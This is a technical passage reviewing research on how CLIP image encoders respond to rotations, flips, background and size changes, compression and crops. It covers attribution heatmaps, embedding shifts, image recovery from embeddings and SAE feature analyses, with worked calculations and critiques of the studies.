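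Researchers can also search for different images with the same embedding. Cadena and colleagues generated varied images for single units of VGG-19, an older image classifier, to discover what the units ignored. Some units in early layers responded almost equally wherever the light and dark bands of a pattern fell. A similar search on CLIP would start from a photo and change it as much as possible while keeping the embedding the same. Asperti's search did the reverse, making small changes to the image to move the embedding as far as possible. The search on CLIP could reveal invariances that nobody had thought to test, but a single pair of images with matching embeddings wouldn't show that the same change leaves the embeddings of other photos unchanged.

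One clear counterexample disproves invariance. These tests cannot prove it for every possible image, but they can put an upper bound on how often it fails. If a developer rotates 300 randomly chosen photos and no label changes, the true failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

That figure applies only to photos like the ones tested. Gruver and colleagues found that vision models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on medical images that differed greatly from their training data. A melanoma classifier should give the same diagnosis however the camera was held, because a skin lesion has no natural upright position. A rotation test on everyday photos would therefore not be enough to show that it does.

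## How CLIP responds to transformed images

Several groups have changed the size, angle, background or quality of photos and measured the effect on CLIP's label, its embedding, or the regions and features behind its prediction. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) measured both accuracy and which part of the picture each prediction relied on.

### Scoring regions by blocking them

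Their explanation method, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), works on one image and one class name at a time:

1. Run the image through CLIP and sort its patch vectors into groups of similar ones with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The paper's examples use seven groups, so one might cover an animal and another the grass.
2. Choose a group and block all attention to its patches in every layer, so that no other vector can take information from them.
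3. Recompute the similarity between the image embedding and the class name.
4. Repeat for every group.

If s is the original similarity and s_k the similarity with group k blocked, the group's weight is

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

Suppose the similarity to "zebra" is 0.30. Blocking the animal lowers it to 0.20, blocking the grass lowers it to 0.26, and blocking the sky lowers it to 0.29. The drops are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, so the animal gets 67% of the weight, the grass 27% and the sky 7%.

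Blocking a region in every layer also removes the information it would have passed on through other patches. Gandelsman and colleagues summed patch contributions, which would count that information toward the patches that received it. Like other heatmaps, though, one made by blocking regions doesn't show which property of a region mattered.

Agarwal and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on ImageNet photos, using pixels instead of SAE features, and CCI beat the best older method in both. CCI's area under the accuracy curve was 0.181 for deletion, where lower is better, compared with 0.246 for the older method. For insertion, where higher is better, it was 0.418 compared with 0.384.

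### Twelve versions of each picture

For their benchmark, COVAR, the researchers took 50 photos from each of 33 ImageNet classes. An image editor placed each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a living room, which gave 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 further versions of each one:

- four in which the object is smaller, made by extending the scene around it
- two from new viewpoints, made by an image generator
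- a horizontal and a vertical flip
- a rotation by a random angle of up to 45 degrees in either direction
- a shift of up to 20% of the picture's width and height
- a crop to the central 60–90% of the picture

An image generator filled the empty borders left by rotating and shifting.

The researchers also sorted the errors by cause. For each wrong answer, they computed the CCI heatmap for the class that CLIP had chosen and compared it with an automatic outline of the object. If the heatmap mainly covered the background, they attributed the error to the background. These are the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

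| Version | Accuracy | Share of errors due to background | Background errors per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5 |
| Horizontal flip | 52.3% | 13.8% | 6.6 |
| Shift | 51.7% | 14.0% | 6.8 |
| Crop | 54.8% | 13.1% | 5.9 |
| Rotation | 42.6% | 16.0% | 9.2 |
| Vertical flip | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2 |
| New viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4 |
| Smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4 |

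Rotating pictures by up to 45 degrees lowered zero-shot CLIP's accuracy by almost ten points, so its labels are not invariant to rotation. The loss varied widely across the 18 models in the benchmark, which include SigLIP models. It was 17.8 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 3.5 points for the best model, a ViT-H trained on five billion filtered image-text pairs. The three models with 32-pixel patches lost the most.

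Unchanged accuracy doesn't establish invariance either. A horizontal flip barely changed accuracy, but it could have corrected some predicted labels and made about as many others wrong.

### Smaller objects make the background matter more

New viewpoints and smaller objects reduced accuracy by about the same amount, but background errors accounted for about two thirds of the increase in errors when the object was smaller, and only about a fifth when the viewpoint was new. The share of errors due to the background rose in all 18 models when the object was smaller, by between 10 and 27 percentage points.

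Agarwal and colleagues also state that new viewpoints raised this share, but their results give this little support. The share rose from 15.6% to 16.8% for ViT-B/16 and fell for four of the 18 models. They dropped the claim from the 2026 workshop version.

One example is a picture of an African elephant on a railway track. CLIP labelled it correctly, and the heatmap covered the elephant. When the elephant was made smaller, the heatmap moved to the background and CLIP labelled the picture "freight car". CLIP often gave pictures with railway tracks labels such as "locomotive" or "bullet train", whatever the object was. An explanation of the first picture would have suggested that CLIP recognised the elephant and ignored the track. That explanation would not hold for the second picture, because shrinking the elephant changed what the prediction relied on.

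CLIP may rely on the background partly because extending the scene leaves so little of the object. The researchers enlarged the scene by a factor of up to eight. If that refers to its width, the original photo shrinks to 28 of the 224 pixels, which is less than two of ViT-B/16's patches across. An object that small may also be grouped with the surrounding patches, so that CCI can't separate the two. The generator may also have added recognisable things to the extended scene. But cropping, which makes the object larger and adds nothing, had the opposite effect, raising accuracy and reducing background errors. This supports the conclusion that the object's size affects how much the background matters.

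The viewpoint result is harder to interpret because a generator produced the new views, and some may no longer show the object clearly. People's accuracy on the same pictures would be a useful baseline.

The effects also differed widely between classes, which the averages don't show. Changing only the background barely affected accuracy for chimpanzees but reduced it by more than 50% for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. Accuracy for zebras fell by almost 30% when they were smaller, compared with about 5% on average across the other transformations. A developer who tested zebras only with flips and rotations would have concluded that the classifier was robust.

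### An error can look as if the object caused it

Agarwal and colleagues also applied CCI to CounterAnimal, the test with animals in easier and harder surroundings. ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easier photos and 46.6% of the harder ones, but the share of errors due to the background was similar, at 6.2% and 7.3%. In most errors, the model confused animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The researchers conclude that backgrounds explain much less of the difference than the benchmark's design implies, and that poses and viewpoints also differ between the two sets.

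This probably understates the role of the background, because CCI explains the score of one class, not its lead over another. Suppose a jaguar's spots and shape contribute 0.24 to "cheetah" and 0.25 to "jaguar", while the grass contributes 0.04 and 0.02. CLIP answers "cheetah", by 0.28 to 0.27. The heatmap for "cheetah" gives 86% of the weight to the animal, so the method attributes the error to the object. But without the grass, CLIP would have answered "jaguar". Computing CCI for the difference between the two scores would reveal the grass's role in the error.

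### How far the embedding moves

Unlike accuracy, a change in the embedding can be measured without choosing classes to compare. In *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025) applied nine common image changes to 13,312 photos from a captioning dataset. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to embed the photos before and after each change, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity and distance. For 2,000 of the photos, they also measured changes in attention and in visible details such as edges.

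Adding noise to an image moved its embedding by far the most. Blur, colour changes and covering small blocks of the image had intermediate effects. Brightness and contrast changes, horizontal flips and slight elastic distortions were among the transformations that moved it least.

The paper is inconsistent about perspective changes. The abstract lists them among the changes with the largest effects, the conclusion places them in the intermediate group, and the discussion of cosine similarities and distances puts them among those with minimal effects. The paper reports the sizes of the shifts only in charts, so the text doesn't show which description is correct.

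The ranking also depends on how strong each change was. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.44 to 0.88, which the software defines as a fraction of the full brightness range. Even at the low end, a mid-grey value would become pure black or pure white about a quarter of the time. The rotations were at most 15 degrees, and the covered blocks filled only 3 to 4% of a 224-by-224 picture. So the experiment shows that extreme noise affects CLIP more than a slight rotation does, but not that CLIP is generally more sensitive to noise than to rotation.

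A small average shift doesn't guarantee a stable label. If two embeddings have length 1 and cosine similarity c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c). The lead of class A over class B is the dot product of the image embedding with t_A − t_B, the difference between their text embeddings, so

$$\lvert\Delta\,\text{lead}\rvert \;\le\; \lVert t_A - t_B\rVert\,\sqrt{2-2c}$$

With c = 0.98, the distance is 0.2. If the two text embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their difference has length 0.63, and the lead can change by up to 0.13. A random shift would typically change it by only about 0.006, because the embedding has 512 dimensions. A random shift would therefore almost never reverse a lead of 0.02, but a shift from A towards B could.

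Transformations shift embeddings systematically. A linear probe may put a large weight on the direction of the shift, as the melanoma probe did with redness.

### Images recovered from one embedding

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, searched for different images that share an embedding. They used versions of CLIP that they had fine-tuned to resist *adversarial* changes, which are tiny changes to the pixels chosen to mislead a model. One of their training methods minimises

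$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\rVert^2$$

Here φ_orig is the original encoder, φ is the one being trained, and δ is a change to the image of at most ε per pixel, with ε set to 4/255 of the brightness range. The training keeps φ's embedding of the image under the worst such change close to φ_orig's embedding of the unchanged image.

To recover a photo from its embedding, Croce and colleagues started with a grey picture containing a little random noise. They adjusted its pixels over 500 steps to maximise the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the photo's. The search used only the photo's embedding, which has 640 numbers in this model. With the robust model, the results were recognisable versions of the original photos, including their colours and some small details.

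Different starting noise led to different pictures. Some were shifted slightly, and some were mirror images of the original, even though the search didn't include flipped copies. This is direct evidence that a photo and something like its mirror image can have nearly the same embedding in these models. That makes sense for encoders trained on captions, which rarely mention which way a subject is facing.

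The evidence is limited because it consists of selected examples, and each recovered picture differs from the original in more than the direction it faces. Over 100 photos, the recovered pictures had an average similarity of 1.00 (rounded) with the originals, but Croce and colleagues did not report a separate figure for the mirrored ones. Flipping the original photos and comparing the embeddings would be a simpler test of how widely the tolerance holds.

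The results for the robust model also reveal little about standard CLIP. The same search on standard CLIP produced pictures that looked like noise, yet it gave them an average similarity of 0.99 with the original photos. The robust model gave the same pictures a similarity of only 0.34. So standard CLIP assigns nearly the same embedding to a photo and a meaningless pattern, which is a failure to tell them apart rather than a useful invariance. Standard CLIP gave the robust model's pictures a similarity of 0.70 with the originals, so pictures that are equivalent for one encoder can be clearly different for the other.

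### Compression changes labels too

Traces of compression are present in CLIP-type embeddings, as the probes of Ramos and colleagues showed. An earlier study tested whether compression also affects predictions. Chen, Namboodiri and Padget (2023), in *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression*, saved test photos as JPEG files at three quality settings and classified them zero-shot with nine CLIP encoders. The table gives average precision over the ten classes in each dataset:

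| Dataset and encoder | Original | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/32 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L/14 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| STL-10, ViT-B/32 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| STL-10, ViT-L/14 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The difference between the datasets probably comes from image size. JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 photo from 32 to 224 pixels wide makes each block 56 pixels wide. STL-10 photos are 96 pixels wide, so their blocks grow to only about 19 pixels. Larger photos would probably lose even less at the same quality setting, so the CIFAR-10 figures overstate the risk for most applications.

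Compression can also correct a wrong label. ViT-B/32 labelled one photo of a ship as an automobile at the original quality and at settings 75 and 50, but labelled it correctly at 25. Because such corrections offset some of the new errors, the drop in precision understates how many labels changed.

The researchers also explained the change in the prediction, instead of explaining the original image alone. They applied Integrated Gradients along a straight path from the original photo x₀ to the compressed one x₁. Because the gradients are added up along the whole path, their total equals the change in the model's loss:

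$$\mathrm{IG}(F, x_0, x_1) = F(x_1) - F(x_0)$$

For a photo of a truck at quality 25, the total was 2.65, which means the probability of "truck" fell by a factor of about 14. This kind of attribution uses the transformed image, so it can account for what changed. But it assigns the change to pixels, so it doesn't show whether a "wheel" feature weakened or a feature for something else appeared.

### SAE features on shifted crops

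In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) compared SAE features on matched pairs of images. They resized each photo to be one patch wider and taller than CLIP's input, then took one crop from the top left and one from the bottom right. With ViT-B/16, each crop has 14 by 14 patches. The crops share 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels, and differ only in where those patches sit and in a one-patch-wide strip along two edges.

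They trained SAEs on the patch vectors of the last layer and recorded where each feature was active in the shared area of both crops. Their Contextual Dependency Score measures how far the activation moved:

$$\mathrm{CDS} = \frac{\text{average earth mover's distance}}{(p-1)\sqrt{2}}$$

The earth mover's distance is the average distance, in patches, that activation must travel to turn one map into the other. The number of patches along each side of a crop is p. The researchers averaged the earth mover's distance over the five images that activated a feature most. For ViT-B/16 the denominator is 18.4, so a score of 0.1 means the activation moved 1.8 patches relative to the picture's content.

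Most features had low scores and stayed with the same content when the image was transformed, but a distinct group moved away from it. Ro and colleagues interpret the features that stayed as responding to local details and those that moved as carrying information about the whole image. For example, one feature labelled "dog" could respond to fur and another to the presence of a dog anywhere in the photo.

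The second kind resembles a known effect in vision transformers, in which a few patch vectors grow unusually large and seem to store information about the whole image. In ViT-B/16, the class token's attention to these large vectors moved by an average of 5.4 patches between the two crops, compared with 2.5 for the other patches.

The score is only a partial test of invariance. Ro and colleagues scale each activation map so that its values add up to 1 before comparing two maps, so a feature that stayed in place but lost half its strength would get a score of zero. A feature that moved might still contribute the same amount to the final embedding. In COVAR, shifting pictures by much more than one patch barely changed ViT-B/16's accuracy. The SAEs also describe patch vectors, not the class token. The experiment tested only small shifts, so it doesn't show how features respond to rotation, rescaling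 or blur. The same method could test those changes if it also recorded each feature's total activation.

### More concepts do not mean more robustness

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations of an encoder can predict its robustness, on the theory that an encoder with more recognisable concepts depends less on any one of them. The study compared 16 robust CLIP encoders with less robust models of the same architectures on five shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and objects in unusual positions.

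The robust encoders represented many distinct concepts. But so did CLIP models trained only on ImageNet photos with their original internet text, and these typically lost more than half their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted tests. The number of concepts was therefore not an indicator of robustness. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that the large number of concepts comes from training on language.

The two groups did differ in that many robust encoders had a few embedding entries far larger than the rest. The researchers measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Normally distributed entries give a kurtosis of 3, while a vector with one entry of 10 and 99 zeros has a kurtosis of about 98. Only robust models had values well above 3, and fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered both kurtosis and robustness.

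These large entries may not have a recognisable meaning, so a list of named concepts could leave out the one property that was informative here. Large entries correlate with robustness across models, but those models also differ in their training data, and some robust encoders lack the large entries. The shifted datasets contain different photos, not transformed copies of the same ones, so a high kurtosis doesn't show that a particular photo would keep its label when rotated.
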